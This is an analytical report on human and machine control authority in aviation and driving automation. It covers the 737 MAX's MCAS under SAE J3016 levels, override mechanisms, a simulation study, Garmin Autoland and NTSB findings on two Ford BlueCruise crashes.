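An autothrottle adjusts engine thrust to hold a speed. With an autopilot, it controls both the aircraft's path and its speed, while the crew watch the instruments, the weather and other traffic. The crew switch the automation on, check that it is doing what they intended and disconnect it if it is not. Their role is very close to that of a Level 2 driver.

Under a strict reading of "sustained", an autopilot may not match Level 2. An autopilot that only holds a heading and an altitude corrects for gusts, just as conventional cruise control corrects for hills. If these corrections do not count as responses to external events, the autopilot belongs at Level 0 with conventional cruise control. An autopilot that follows navigation signals fits Level 2 better, because the signals serve roughly the same purpose as lane markings. Even so, it does not normally keep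 its distance from the aircraft ahead, as adaptive cruise control does from the car ahead.

The comparison with Level 2 is still reasonable because the division of roles between human and machine is central to J3016, and that division is nearly the same here. But the comparison depends more on what the crew does than on what the autopilot can sense.

#### Automatic landing

In an automatic landing, the autopilot follows radio beams down to the runway and raises the nose just before touchdown, while the autothrottle reduces thrust. Many systems then steer the aircraft along the runway. The crew choose when to use the system. They must stay within its limits, including those on runway equipment and wind strength, which together amount to what SAE calls an operational design domain.

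Automatic landing is Level 2, even though the aircraft can land in fog with nobody moving the controls. The system does not look for vehicles or other aircraft on the runway. Controllers and the crew have to make sure that the runway is clear, and the crew have to break off the landing if something is wrong, so the answer to the third question is no. J3016 has a similar case in cars, a Level 2 parking feature that steers and controls the speed through one set manoeuvre while the driver supervises.

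Fallback is harder to match to the SAE levels. Some automatic landing systems, known as fail-operational, can complete the landing after a single failure, while simpler ones disconnect and leave the pilot to take over. A fail-operational system performs some of its own fallback, which in a car is characteristic of Level 4. This doesn't change the classification under J3016, because its sequence of questions places the function at Level 2 before reaching fallback.

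#### Supervising and noticing

MCAS and Level 2 systems both depend on a human to correct them, but J3016 shows that they demand different things of that person. Supervising a Level 2 system means watching it and routinely stepping in. SAE International gives the example of a driver who notices that adaptive cruise control isn't keeping its distance in a bend and brakes.

At Level 0, there is no such system to supervise. Under the standard, the driver need only be "receptive to evident vehicle system failures", such as a broken tie rod in the steering linkage. Drivers would notice this failure without monitoring the tie rods.

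Boeing similarly expected pilots to notice an MCAS failure without having watched the system beforehand. That can be a fair expectation if the failure is evident to the people who have to deal with it.

### Two objections

One objection to placing MCAS at Level 0 is that its intervention on Lion Air flight 610 does not seem momentary. It activated more than 20 times in about six minutes.

The objection is mistaken because duration is not the test. Stability control that brakes individual wheels again and again on a long icy bend is still stability control. MCAS's repeated commands also came from a false sensor reading, and J3016 does not change a feature's level because it performs badly. If a faulty sensor made stability control brake one wheel every few seconds, the car would be dangerous, but the fault would not make it a Level 1 car.

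Level 0 is the right label for MCAS, but it doesn't indicate how much trouble a function can cause when it fails. J3016 excludes momentary systems on the grounds that they leave the driver's role unchanged. On the accident flights, MCAS didn't change the pilots' formal role, but it greatly changed their work because they had to keep trimming and pulling against it.

The other objection is that MCAS had a different purpose from the systems J3016 excludes. Those systems intervene in potentially hazardous situations, and J3016's definition of an active safety system requires a purpose "primarily focused on improving safety rather than comfort, convenience, or general driver assistance". Boeing added MCAS to bring the feel of the control column within the certification rules. It would have acted in a steep turn even if the pilot was flying well and the aircraft was in no danger.

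The rules on column feel exist for safety, because a pilot can more easily pull too far if the column becomes lighter as the aircraft nears a stall. But classifying MCAS as an active safety system on that basis stretches the definition, since many parts of a car exist partly for safety without being active safety systems.

MCAS should therefore not be called an active safety system, but the objection does not move it out of Level 0. A function stays at Level 0, whatever its purpose, if it does not take over part of the driving on a sustained basis. Conventional cruise control, for example, is at Level 0, although drivers use it mainly for convenience.

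J3016 names three actors in driving: the human user, the driving automation system, and the vehicle's other systems and components. Equipment like MCAS fits in the third group, along with power steering. In many cars, power steering gives less help at high speed so that the wheel feels heavier, and Boeing wanted a similar effect from MCAS. But ordinary power steering changes the effort of turning the wheel and leaves the turning to the driver. MCAS produced the heavier feel by moving the stabilizer, which also changed the aircraft's path, so its method was more like that of stability control.

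### A separate class for temporary interventions

Level 0 covers a car with no electronics at all and a car that can brake itself to a halt. Shi, Gasser and colleagues (2020), in *The Principles of Operation Framework*, object that this hides functions with a large effect on road safety. They propose sorting all such functions by their "principle of operation" first and assigning levels afterwards. J3016 now includes a summary of the scheme, which has three classes:

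- Class A functions inform or warn the driver. A lane departure warning affects the car only if the driver reacts to it.
- Class B functions automate part or all of the driving on a sustained basis. The SAE levels from 1 to 5 apply only to this class.
- Class C functions intervene temporarily, as automatic emergency braking does.

Three of the four authors had already described the scheme in a 2017 conference paper, *Comprehensive Definitions for Automated Driving and ADAS*. In it, Gasser, Frey and colleagues complain that people had usually forced functions such as emergency braking into Level 1. They divide class C according to how much the system takes over and how close the danger is. A hazard is "abstract" when something is wrong but no collision is imminent, and "concrete" when a collision is about to happen.

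| What the system does | Abstract hazard | Concrete hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects or strengthens the driver's action | Steers back a car that is leaving its lane | Adds brake pressure once the driver starts to brake |
| Acts in the driver's place | Takes limited control when the driver is incapacitated, aiming to stop soon | Brakes automatically |
| Takes over completely | Drives for as long as it takes to reach a safe stop | Resolves the emergency, then manages the return to the driver |

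MCAS fits the general description of class C in J3016, a momentary, intermittent action on the vehicle's motion. In the table, it belongs at the top left because it adjusted the effect of the pilot's actions when the angle of attack was high but the aircraft had not stalled. A stick pusher is closer to automatic braking than MCAS is.

The placement is approximate because Gasser and colleagues limit their scheme to vehicle guidance, meaning the choice of a path and speed in response to the road and other traffic. They exclude vehicle stabilisation, the small continuous corrections that keep a vehicle on the chosen path, and add that stability control senses its surroundings only indirectly. They accept that someone could extend the scheme to cover stabilisation. MCAS sensed the airflow over its own aircraft but did not detect traffic or terrain, so on a strict reading it falls outside the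 current scheme along with stability control, though it would be a natural candidate for an extended one.

The scheme also assumes that a class C function steps in because whoever is driving has made a mistake, failed to act or run out of time. MCAS compensated for a property of the aircraft, whether or not the pilot had done anything wrong.

Gasser and colleagues also require class C functions to be designed so that a significant action by the driver can override them or switch them off, though they expect drivers will seldom manage this in an emergency. The original MCAS only partly met this condition, because the trim switches interrupted it but pulling on the control column did not.

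## Who can overrule whom

On the original 737 MAX, a pilot could stop MCAS by pressing a trim switch on the control wheel but not by pulling back on the column. These facts conflict on whether the pilot or the system had the final say. Control authority is easier to judge by considering separately what the system moves, how far, for how long, whether it can act again, which human input interrupts it, and whether anyone can switch it off.

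### The parts of control authority

| System | What it moves | How far | Whether it can repeat | What interrupts it | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCAS, original | Stabilizer | Up to 2.5 degrees per command | Yes, without limit | Electric trim switches | Cutout switches, which also disable electric trim |
| MCAS, redesigned | Stabilizer | Up to 2.5 degrees per event, within an overall limit | Only after the angle of attack has fallen | Electric trim switches; the column can also counter its full effect | The same cutout switches |
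| Airbus angle-of-attack protection | Elevator and stabilizer | As far as it takes to stay below the maximum angle | Acts continuously near the limit | Pushing the sidestick forward; pulling harder has no effect | None of its own |
| Boeing 777 and 787 limits | Adds resistance to the pilot's controls | Resistance grows past the limit | Acts continuously near the limit | More force from the pilot | A switch that disconnects the main flight computers |
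| Automatic emergency braking | Brakes | Up to full braking | Yes, at each new hazard | In many cars, pressing the accelerator hard or steering away | Often a menu setting |
| Level 2 | Steering, engine power and brakes | Enough for ordinary driving | Acts continuously | Braking, steering or a cancel button | Yes |
| Level 3 | Steering, engine power and brakes | Enough for the whole driving task, including emergencies | Acts continuously | Braking, steering or a cancel button | Yes |

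A limit on each movement does little to restrict a system that can act any number of times. According to the NTSB, Boeing's safety assessment considered an uncommanded activation of MCAS "to maximum authority". Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the stabilizer at the rate and for the duration of an MCAS command, so it apparently treated a single command, or 2.5 degrees, as the maximum. In the last minute of Lion Air flight 610, repeated MCAS commands moved the stabilizer about twice as far.

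How easily a person can overrule automation also depends on which control it moves, because some controls stay where the automation leaves them. When a car's stability control releases a brake, the wheel turns freely again and the driver has nothing to undo. When MCAS stopped, the stabilizer stayed where MCAS had left it, so a pilot who interrupted a command still had to reverse the movement already made. Level 2 systems are more like stability control, because the steering responds normally when the driver takes the wheel, even if the car is in a bad position on the road.

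### Hard and soft limits

Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners place hard limits on the pilot's commands. If the pilot pulls the sidestick all the way back, the computers raise the nose only until the wing reaches its maximum permitted angle of attack. They also cap the bank angle, at 67 degrees in normal flight.

Boeing's fly-by-wire airliners, the 777 and 787, have soft limits. The controls resist the pilot as the aircraft slows towards a stall or banks beyond about 35 degrees, but the pilot can exceed the limit by using more force. The 737 MAX has neither soft limits nor hard ones that the pilot cannot exceed, because cables connect its control column to the hydraulic units that move the elevator.

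The argument for hard limits is that some emergencies leave no time for judgement. A crew that suddenly sees a hillside ahead can pull fully back on the controls and get close to the steepest climb the wing allows, without working out how near they are to a stall. The argument for soft limits is that designers cannot foresee every emergency, and a pilot may prefer a damaged aircraft to a collision. Supporters of soft limits often cite a China Airlines 747 that fell into a dive over the Pacific in 1985. The crew pulled out at about five times the force of gravity, roughly double the normal design limit, and landed with a damaged tail. However, a gentler pull might also have worked, and flight-envelope protection might have prevented the dive.

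Hard limits depend more on accurate sensors because a pilot cannot override one, even when false data triggers it, as happened on Qantas flight 72 in 2008. Partly for this reason, Airbus aircraft have three angle-of-attack sensors, while the original MCAS used only one.

When a pilot's command would exceed a flight limit, Airbus computers carry out only part of it. MCAS instead left the pilot's elevator command unchanged and moved the horizontal stabilizer, a larger surface, against it.

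### What "override" means

Press accounts often describe the 737 MAX crews as powerless. American Machinist's *FAA Directs New Inspections for 737 MAX Operators*, for instance, describes two crashes in which the crews were "unable to override automated responses". Curran, Kennings and Shin (2024) go further in *Analysis and Prevention of MCAS-Induced Crashes*, writing that Boeing designed the original MCAS with "absolute authority" and that there was "not even a switch" to cut off its control of the stabilizer.

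MCAS, the automatic trim system on the Boeing 737 MAX, did not have absolute authority over the pilots. The NTSB records that pilots could stop or reverse its commands at any time with their thumb-operated trim switches, and that the crew of the Lion Air flight before the one that crashed stopped it with the cutout switches.

Still, the phrase "absolute authority" is partly accurate. Pulling back on the column, the natural response to a falling nose, did not stop MCAS, and the trim switches stopped it only temporarily. The pilots also could not switch off MCAS alone. Either cutout switch on the MAX disconnected both the automatic trim and the pilots' electric trim, whereas one of the two switches on the earlier 737 NG disconnected only the automatic trim.

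The NTSB's account is accurate about any given moment, because pressing the trim switch always interrupted MCAS. It is less informative about a whole flight, because MCAS could activate again and the pilot had to counter it each time. The Lion Air captain did so more than 20 times. "Override" can therefore mean interrupting a command, undoing its effect, holding the aircraft steady against it, or preventing the next one. Pilots could interrupt MCAS and undo its effect with the trim switches. They could hold the aircraft steady against it with the column, but only for a while. To prevent further commands, they had to give up electric trim, extend the flaps or engage the autopilot.

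US certification rules draw a similar distinction. According to the NTSB, the rule on stability augmentation requires that pilots can initially counteract a failure without exceptional skill or strength. They may deactivate the system or override it through "movement of the flight controls in the normal sense", such as pulling back to raise the nose. Boeing concluded that pilots could return the aircraft to level flight with the column alone or with trim. That may well have been true after one MCAS command, but the column alone was not enough after several.

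The redesign set a stricter condition, that pilots must now be able to overrule MCAS with the column alone. Several people who commented on a draft of the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), the rule that required the new software, wanted Boeing to remove MCAS. The FAA replied that the aircraft met its safety standards with the new MCAS and remained safe to fly if MCAS failed. Without MCAS, the column would not become heavier as it should at a high angle of attack, but the pilot could still push it forward to lower the nose.

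Boeing could sharply reduce MCAS's authority partly because the aircraft can continue flying and land safely without it. FAA rules allow a single failure to disable such a system, so the software can shut MCAS off when its sensors disagree and leave the pilots in control.

### Disengagement by SAE level

The 2021 edition of SAE International's J3016 lists the roles of the user and the driving automation system at each level, including what the system does when the user wants it to stop.

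| Level | When the user asks the system to disengage |
|---|---|
| 0 | There is no sustained automation to disengage, but other vehicle systems may intervene briefly |
| 1 and 2 | It disengages immediately |
| 3 | It disengages immediately |
| 4 and 5 | It may delay, and where appropriate disengages only once the car has reached a minimal risk condition or a driver is driving |

J3016 is descriptive, so it does not make a delay in handing back control at Level 2 illegal. But a feature that kept control when the driver tried to take over would not fit the standard's description of Level 2, in which the driver can take over all of the driving "whenever required or desired".

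Systems at Levels 1 to 3 release control immediately because the human must be able to correct them or take over. At Level 4, the car does not need anyone to take over, and the person asking for control may be a passenger who has just woken up. A car that keeps driving until this person is holding the wheel is probably safer than one that releases control at once.

J3016 doesn't specify whether a driver must be able to stop Level 0 functions such as emergency braking and stability control, because they are outside its scope. A Level 0 function may therefore be able to resist the driver strongly or not at all. By analogy, an Airbus hard limit would be Level 0 and can block a pilot's command, while an autopilot would be Level 2 and the pilot can disconnect it with a button.

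A car's power to resist its driver can be high at Level 0, should be absent from Level 1 to Level 3, and may return at Level 4, so it does not rise steadily with the level of automation. A Level 3 car does far more of the driving than MCAS did of the flying, yet its driver should be able to overrule it much more easily than pilots could overrule MCAS.

Moving to a lower level of automation can also leave the more forceful system active. According to *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a car may have crash avoidance features alongside driving automation at any level. A driver who cancels a Level 2 feature returns to Level 0, where automatic emergency braking can still stop the car. On the 737 MAX, MCAS could act only when the autopilot was off, so pilots who disconnected the autopilot, which they could easily overrule, allowed a system that was harder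 to overrule to act.

### Simulating three versions of MCAS

Whether the human or the machine should have priority is partly an empirical question. Curran and colleagues, computer scientists at the University of Michigan, studied it by simulating the original MCAS, the redesigned version and an alternative of their own. They argue that Boeing made the same mistake twice by giving fixed priority first to the software and then to the pilot. Either can be wrong, so whichever always has priority becomes a single point of failure.

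#### The set-up

The researchers used JSBSim, an open-source flight simulator, and added a scripted pilot, a replaceable MCAS module and a tool for corrupting sensor readings. They rebuilt both Boeing versions of MCAS from public sources. They ran 225 simulated take-offs and 100 landings at different speeds and altitudes to check the basic flying. They also recreated Lion Air 610 with a sensor offset of about 15 degrees, although the flight recorder showed an offset nearer 20. The simulated path closely followed the flight-tracking data. When the simulated pilot did nothing after the first false activation, the aircraft dived almost at once.

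They then injected three kinds of fault into one angle-of-attack sensor:

- a sudden error, in which the reading jumps to a fixed value, as on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302;
- a delta error, which adds a constant amount to the true angle, as on Lion Air 610;
- a gradual error, in which the reading drifts away from the true angle.

In most of these tests, the fault began 100 seconds into the flight and lasted 50 seconds, and the pilot reacted after five seconds. The researchers separately varied the size of the error, its duration and the pilot's reaction time to find when the aircraft became unrecoverable.

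In two further tests, the pilot caused the danger. In one, the pilot raised the nose to between 20 and 90 degrees, stalled the aircraft and began to recover five seconds later. In the other, the pilot raised the nose to 50 degrees, and the researchers varied the delay before recovery.

#### The results

The figures below, from an earlier version of the paper by Curran and colleagues, show the point at which each design began to fail. The duration is measured from 100 seconds, the assumed start of the error.

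| Test | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS | Proposed MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden error: false reading | 17 degrees | No failure | No failure |
| Delta error: added amount | 13.9 degrees | No failure | No failure |
| Duration of an 18-degree error | About 40 seconds | No failure | No failure |
| Pilot's reaction time to an 18-degree error | 2.8 seconds | No failure | No failure |
| Steady drift | 1.5 degrees per second | No failure | No failure |
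| Pilot-induced stall: nose-up angle | 51.5 degrees | 46.3 degrees | 51.5 degrees |
| Pilot-induced stall: reaction time | 5.6 seconds | 3.9 seconds | 5.6 seconds |

The redesigned MCAS survived every sensor fault. As the researchers acknowledge, this was expected because only one sensor was wrong and the new software compares both sensors. But it did worse than the original when the pilot caused the stall. The original kept pushing the nose down until the aircraft recovered, whereas the new version acted once and stopped, leaving the pilot about 1.7 seconds less to react.

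The proposed design, SA-MCAS, matched the better of the two Boeing versions in every test. It estimates the angle of attack by two indirect methods, one based on the geometry of the airflow and the other on a model of how the aircraft flies. If these estimates agree, it compares them with each physical sensor and discards any reading that is too far off. MCAS does nothing if no reading remains, but if a remaining reading indicates a stall, it can act repeatedly, as the original version did.

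Curran and colleagues argue that this would also catch a case the redesigned MCAS would miss, in which both sensors give the same wrong angle. That follows from the design if the fault does not also corrupt the indirect estimates, but they report no separate figures for this case.

#### What the simulation leaves out

The scripted pilot fights the original MCAS with the wrong tool. Real pilots had electric trim switches, which interrupted MCAS and delayed its next command. The simulated pilot turns the trim wheel by hand, while MCAS acts every 11 seconds regardless. One degree of stabilizer movement takes 18 turns of the wheel, so undoing a full command before the next one requires:

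18 × 2.5 ÷ 11 ≈ 4.1 turns per second

The simulated pilot manages 3.5, so it falls further behind with every command even when it reacts instantly. The researchers found that the aircraft was unrecoverable after the third activation and described this as consistent with both crashes. But they note elsewhere in the paper that the captain of Lion Air 610 recovered the aircraft 21 times in a row, which does not fit their finding. Their figures for the original MCAS are therefore too pessimistic for a pilot who used the trim switches well.

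The stall tests have a different weakness. They evaluate MCAS as a system for recovering from stalls, but the FAA found that the aircraft's basic stall characteristics met the rules without it. An airline pilot who held the nose 50 degrees up would also get the stick shaker's warning and could push the column forward. The tests show that reducing a system's authority can have drawbacks, but they are weak evidence that the redesigned 737 MAX is less safe in a stall.

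All the results are also limited because the researchers had no access to Boeing's software, tested each fault on its own, and used a scripted pilot without the feel or judgement of a real one. They recommend hundreds of simulated flight hours with real pilots before anyone flies SA-MCAS.

Their argument against fixed priority is sound, but SA-MCAS doesn't really choose between pilot and machine. Its algorithm checks the sensors, not the pilot's actions, and once it accepts a reading, it acts much as the original MCAS did. The improvement comes from better sensing, which would help under almost any division of authority. The researchers also suggest letting pilots disable SA-MCAS if its algorithm goes wrong, which would give the pilot the final say. They admit that this might seem to contradict their original aim.

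### Ground collision avoidance

The argument for overruling a pilot is strongest when the pilot has passed out or does not know which way is up. Fighter pilots face both risks, and hard turns can make them pass out by draining blood from the brain. They may also fail to notice the ground approaching while concentrating on a target.

The US Air Force introduced an automatic ground collision avoidance system on its F-16s in 2014. The system continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the pilot is about to run out of room to avoid the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, then returns control. The pilot can interrupt the maneuver with a switch on the control stick.

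The system acts only at almost the last moment because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. An early warning or a gentle correction would interfere with normal flying, and pilots might turn the system off. By the time it acts, a conscious pilot would usually have pulled up already, so it rarely overrules a deliberate decision.

In 2016, a student pilot in Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn and his F-16 dived towards the ground. The aircraft's automated system pulled it up while his instructor was shouting over the radio for him to recover. Lockheed Martin, the F-16's manufacturer, credits the system with saving more than ten pilots since 2014. Real rescues are better evidence than a simulation, but this count comes from the manufacturer and does not include any harm from unwanted activations.

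Other air forces want the system too. According to Liberty Times' *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026), one of Taiwan's F-16Vs crashed into the sea in January 2026, and Taiwan then wrote to the head of the US Air Force asking for faster work on installing the system. The United States released new flight software for testing that July. According to Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים*, Israel's defence ministry has signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to equip its F-16s with a similar system that would take over even if the pilot were unconscious.

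Ground collision avoidance is analogous to SAE Level 0, because it intervenes briefly and leaves the pilot flying. It has much more authority than MCAS over where the aircraft goes, but it acts only when a crash is imminent, and the pilot can stop it with one press of a switch.

### Emergency autoland

Many light aircraft carry a single pilot, and the passengers may not know how to land if the pilot can't. Garmin, which makes cockpit electronics, developed Autoland for this situation. It takes full control, chooses an airport, radios air traffic control and lands. Ryan (2026) reports in *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval* that US and European regulators have approved Autoland for the Pilatus PC-12 PRO, a single-engine turboprop.

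Anyone on board can start Autoland by pressing a button. The Epic E1000 AX, a turboprop, has several of these buttons around the cabin, according to *Epic E1000 AX Autoland Earns FAA Certification* (Ryan, 2026). Autoland can also start by itself, for example after a loss of cabin pressure. A pilot who is able to fly can cancel it with the autopilot disconnect button.

Autoland's role is closest to that of a Level 4 system because it requires nothing from the people on board, although it relies on air traffic controllers to keep other aircraft out of the way. J3016 allows a Level 4 system to delay disengaging when asked, but Autoland disengages immediately. A system that can operate without a human can therefore still let one take control without delay.

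*More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports that regulators first certified Autoland in May 2020 and that more than 2,500 aircraft had it by October 2026. Daleo counts only one activation in a real emergency. In December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado, and Autoland started automatically and landed it safely. The aircraft's operator said that both pilots were conscious, had put on oxygen masks and decided to leave the system on.

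The King Air crew could have taken over and chose not to, so this flight tested Autoland's ability to land more than its ability to overrule pilots. One successful landing is also too little evidence to estimate how often Autoland would fail or take control from a pilot who did not need help.

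## What pilots and drivers know about the system

The controls that stop MCAS or a Level 2 system only help a pilot or driver who realises they need to use them. They may not realise this because they don't know the system exists or because they misread what it is doing. They may also understand the system well but miss a hazard because it has coped so far and they have stopped watching.

The 737 MAX pilots were flying by hand and had good reason to pay attention, but they lacked information about the system that overrode their inputs. Drivers of Level 2 cars generally know that they have switched on driver assistance, and the greater danger is that they stop looking at the road.

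### Why pilots had not heard of MCAS

The 737 MAX had been carrying passengers for 17 months when Lion Air flight 610 crashed, but most of its pilots did not know that MCAS existed. Two Boeing employees had described MCAS to Southwest Airlines in July 2014, on two slides of a 75-page presentation, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The slides covered the system's purpose and the slight movement of the trim wheel when it acted, but this information did not reach Southwest's pilots.

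On 30 March 2016, Boeing managers approved extending MCAS to low speeds. A few hours later, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the flight crew operations manual, which describes the aircraft's systems to its pilots. He wrote that MCAS was "completely transparent to the flight crew", meaning they would not notice it, and that it operated far outside normal flight. The FAA agreed to the removal.

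Forkner's description fit the early high-speed version of MCAS better than the one Boeing had just approved. He may not have known about the change. The committee found no evidence that anyone had told him, and the two managers who had approved it said he should have been told but were not certain that he was. One of them, the chief project engineer Michael Teal, admitted that he had approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly.

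Manufacturers have a reasonable case for leaving some functions out of a manual. An Airbus A320's operations manual is about 2,700 pages long, and pilots cannot remember everything in it. Boeing also expected pilots to treat an unwanted MCAS command as a runaway stabilizer, an emergency they already knew. Pilots could use the cutout switches without knowing why the stabilizer was moving, as the Lion Air crew on the earlier flight to Jakarta did. But an off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit told that crew to cut power to the stabilizer motor.

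This case is weaker for a function that can push the nose down when it fails. Boeing's engineers had treated pilots' knowledge as part of the protection against such a failure. In November 2012, one of them asked colleagues whether pilots trained on MCAS would respond quickly enough to a runaway in a tightening turn. In internal documents from 2015 to 2018, Boeing rated that failure as hazardous rather than catastrophic, on the condition of "pilot training to recognize the runaway and use of teamwork". General training on runaway stabilizers might have met this condition on paper, but it could not have taught pilots that this runaway would start again after they trimmed against it.

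Pilots' unions at American Airlines and Southwest objected strongly once they learned of MCAS. Dan Carey, then president of the American Airlines pilots' union, told Congress that Boeing had made a "huge error of omission".

Eight days after the Lion Air crash, Boeing issued a bulletin warning that a false angle-of-attack reading could cause nose-down trim in manual flight. The bulletin did not name MCAS, but Boeing named it in a message to airlines a few days later. Pilots therefore had a published description of the problem before the Ethiopian Airlines crash, but it was not enough to save that crew, because the stabilizer was already badly out of position when they used the cutout switches.

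### An alert that worked on one aircraft in five

Even a pilot who had read about MCAS would have had trouble telling when it was active. Boeing had rejected an MCAS indicator light. The trim wheels beside the pilots turn whenever the stabilizer moves, including in normal flight when the speed trim system acts, so a turning wheel was not alarming in itself.

The 737 MAX was supposed to have an alert that at least pointed to the faulty sensor. The main flight display should have shown the words AOA DISAGREE when readings from the two angle-of-attack sensors differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. The alert had been standard on the 737 NG since 2006, but it did not work on most MAX aircraft.

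The cause was a software link between the alert and a separate display, the AOA indicator, a small dial that shows the angle itself. Airlines paid extra for the dial, and fewer than 20 percent of the MAX aircraft delivered before the Lion Air crash had it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure traced the link through several changes of mind:

- In January 2014, a joint review by Boeing and its software supplier, now called Collins Aerospace, concluded that the alert should depend on the dial.
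- In November 2014, Boeing reversed this, and Collins delivered software without the link.
- In May 2015, Boeing reported a different fault, in which the alert could appear at the same time as a message that the sensor data was invalid.
- In July 2015, Collins fixed that fault by making the software check for the dial first, which restored the link. Boeing tested the fix and accepted it without noticing this effect.

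Boeing discovered the problem in August 2017, three months after the MAX entered service. It decided that the missing alert did not affect safety and postponed the repair until 2020. One employee argued for a bulletin to tell pilots "what they may be missing". Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. A year later, it gave Lion Air a manual that still described and illustrated a working alert. By the time of the crash, about 200 aircraft were flying without the alert, including those of Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines.

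Boeing and the FAA have both maintained that the alert was not critical to safety because it did not direct pilots to take any specific action. But the FAA told the committee that the alert had to work on every MAX because it was part of the design the agency had approved.

The alert would probably have done little for a crew already struggling with MCAS, because it named the sensor, and a pilot who had never heard of MCAS had no reason to connect the sensor with the stabilizer. It would have been more useful on the ground. On the flight to Jakarta, a working alert could have told the crew, and then the mechanics, that a sensor installed that day was faulty. The captain reported a problem after landing, but his log entry did not mention the stick shaker or the most useful thing the crew had learned, which was to use the cutout switches. The next crew took over the aircraft with the same fault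 and without this information.

### Several alerts at once

In the runaway stabilizer that pilots practise, the one obvious sign is that the trim keeps moving in one direction. On the 737 MAX, a false angle-of-attack reading activated MCAS and also made the airspeed and altitude instruments on the two sides of the cockpit disagree, because the aircraft's computers use the angle to correct those measurements. Besides the stick shaker, the crew flying to Jakarta faced the alerts IAS DISAGREE for airspeed, ALT DISAGREE for altitude and FEEL DIFF PRESS for a fault in the system that adjusts the column's resistance.

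These alerts indicated unreliable instruments or an approaching stall, and none indicated a problem with the stabilizer. MCAS also paused between commands, so the trim looked less like a runaway. A crew following their training could therefore reasonably begin with the wrong checklist.

In 2019, the NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests of unwanted MCAS commands had left out the other alerts that a faulty sensor would cause. It is hard to argue that Boeing had not foreseen those alerts. Notes from a June 2016 Boeing meeting, obtained by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, recorded that a false high reading would make other systems react, including the stick shaker, and that MCAS was "small in comparison". The participants took this as a reason not to redesign MCAS. They do not seem to have considered that the other warnings could make the MCAS problem harder to notice.

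This kind of confusion also occurs in cars, where a system can change modes on its own with only a small change on the dashboard. Before the San Antonio crash described below, Ford's system twice switched from a hands-free mode to one that required the driver's hands on the wheel. The driver put his hands back within two seconds of each alert, a simple action he could take without working out what had changed.

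### Two crashes with BlueCruise

BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped motorways. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es in this hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles in separate crashes eight days apart. The main source on both crashes is the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

| | San Antonio, 24 February 2024 | Philadelphia, 3 March 2024 |
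|---|---|---|
| Time and place | 9:48 pm, Interstate 10 | 3:16 am, a work zone on Interstate 95 |
| Ford's speed at impact | 74.7 mph | 72.4 mph |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph |
| What it hit | A Honda CR-V stopped in the centre lane | A Hyundai Elantra stopped behind a disabled Toyota Prius |
| Deaths | The Honda's driver | The drivers of the Elantra and the Prius |
| State of the Ford's driver | Police found no signs of intoxication | Estimated blood alcohol of 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, against a legal standard of 0.08; cannabis in the blood |
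| Probable distraction | Navigation screen | Mobile phone |
| Last distraction alert | 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
| Braking or evasive steering | None, by driver or car | None, by driver or car |

Both Ford drivers had minor injuries. In each crash, a driver ahead of the Ford had just swerved around the stopped vehicles. The Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the legal limit, which may explain why he had stopped in a motorway lane.

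Ford did not expect its emergency braking to recognise a stopped car reliably at such speeds in the dark, so avoiding a collision depended on the drivers. The NTSB concluded that both drivers had enough opportunity to see the hazard and begin to avoid it. It attributed their failure to distraction and overreliance on the automation, and in Philadelphia also to alcohol and speeding.

#### The driver who kept glancing away

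BlueCruise tracks the driver's eyes and head with a camera on the steering column. If the driver looks away from the road for five continuous seconds, the car gives a visual warning, usually with a chime. If the driver still does not look back, the warnings become more urgent, and the car eventually brakes to a crawl or a stop.

The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station. The monitoring system recorded where he looked in the last five seconds.

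| Seconds before impact | Where the driver was looking | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Centre screen | 1.4 seconds |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 seconds |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Centre screen | 1.6 seconds |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 seconds |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Centre screen | 1.0 seconds |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 seconds |

During the longest of these looks at the screen, the car travelled more than 50 metres. The system classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, because any look at the road lasting at least 0.2 seconds restarted its five-second timer. A driver could in principle avoid alerts indefinitely by looking away for almost five seconds at a time and glancing at the road for 0.2 seconds in between, with their eyes off the road about 96 percent of the time.

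Drivers often miss hazards in a glance that short, especially unexpected ones. The NTSB cites laboratory work in which people watched very short clips of road scenes. They could spot most hazards in under half a second when half the clips contained one, but they missed 57 percent when only one clip in a hundred did. A stopped car on a quiet motorway at night is also a rare hazard.

The driver had received two alerts in the last 30 seconds, each for looking away for at least five continuous seconds. Altogether, he had looked away for 14 to 20 of those 30 seconds. He later told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road". He may have believed it, since he had looked up often, but his claim doesn't match the recorded glances.

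#### The driver who appeared to look ahead

In Philadelphia, the system recorded that the driver was facing the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before the crash and rated her attentive with high confidence. But a photograph it took two seconds before the crash shows her forearms on the wheel and her left hand holding a dark, rectangular object that looks like a phone.

Investigators recreated her position in another Mach-E. They asked a driver to look at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel, first upright and then sideways. The system recorded "Front Windshield" every time. The camera sits on the steering column and points at the driver's face, so it does not capture the space between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. The system could not tell from the angle of the eyes alone whether the driver was looking at the phone or at the road beyond it.

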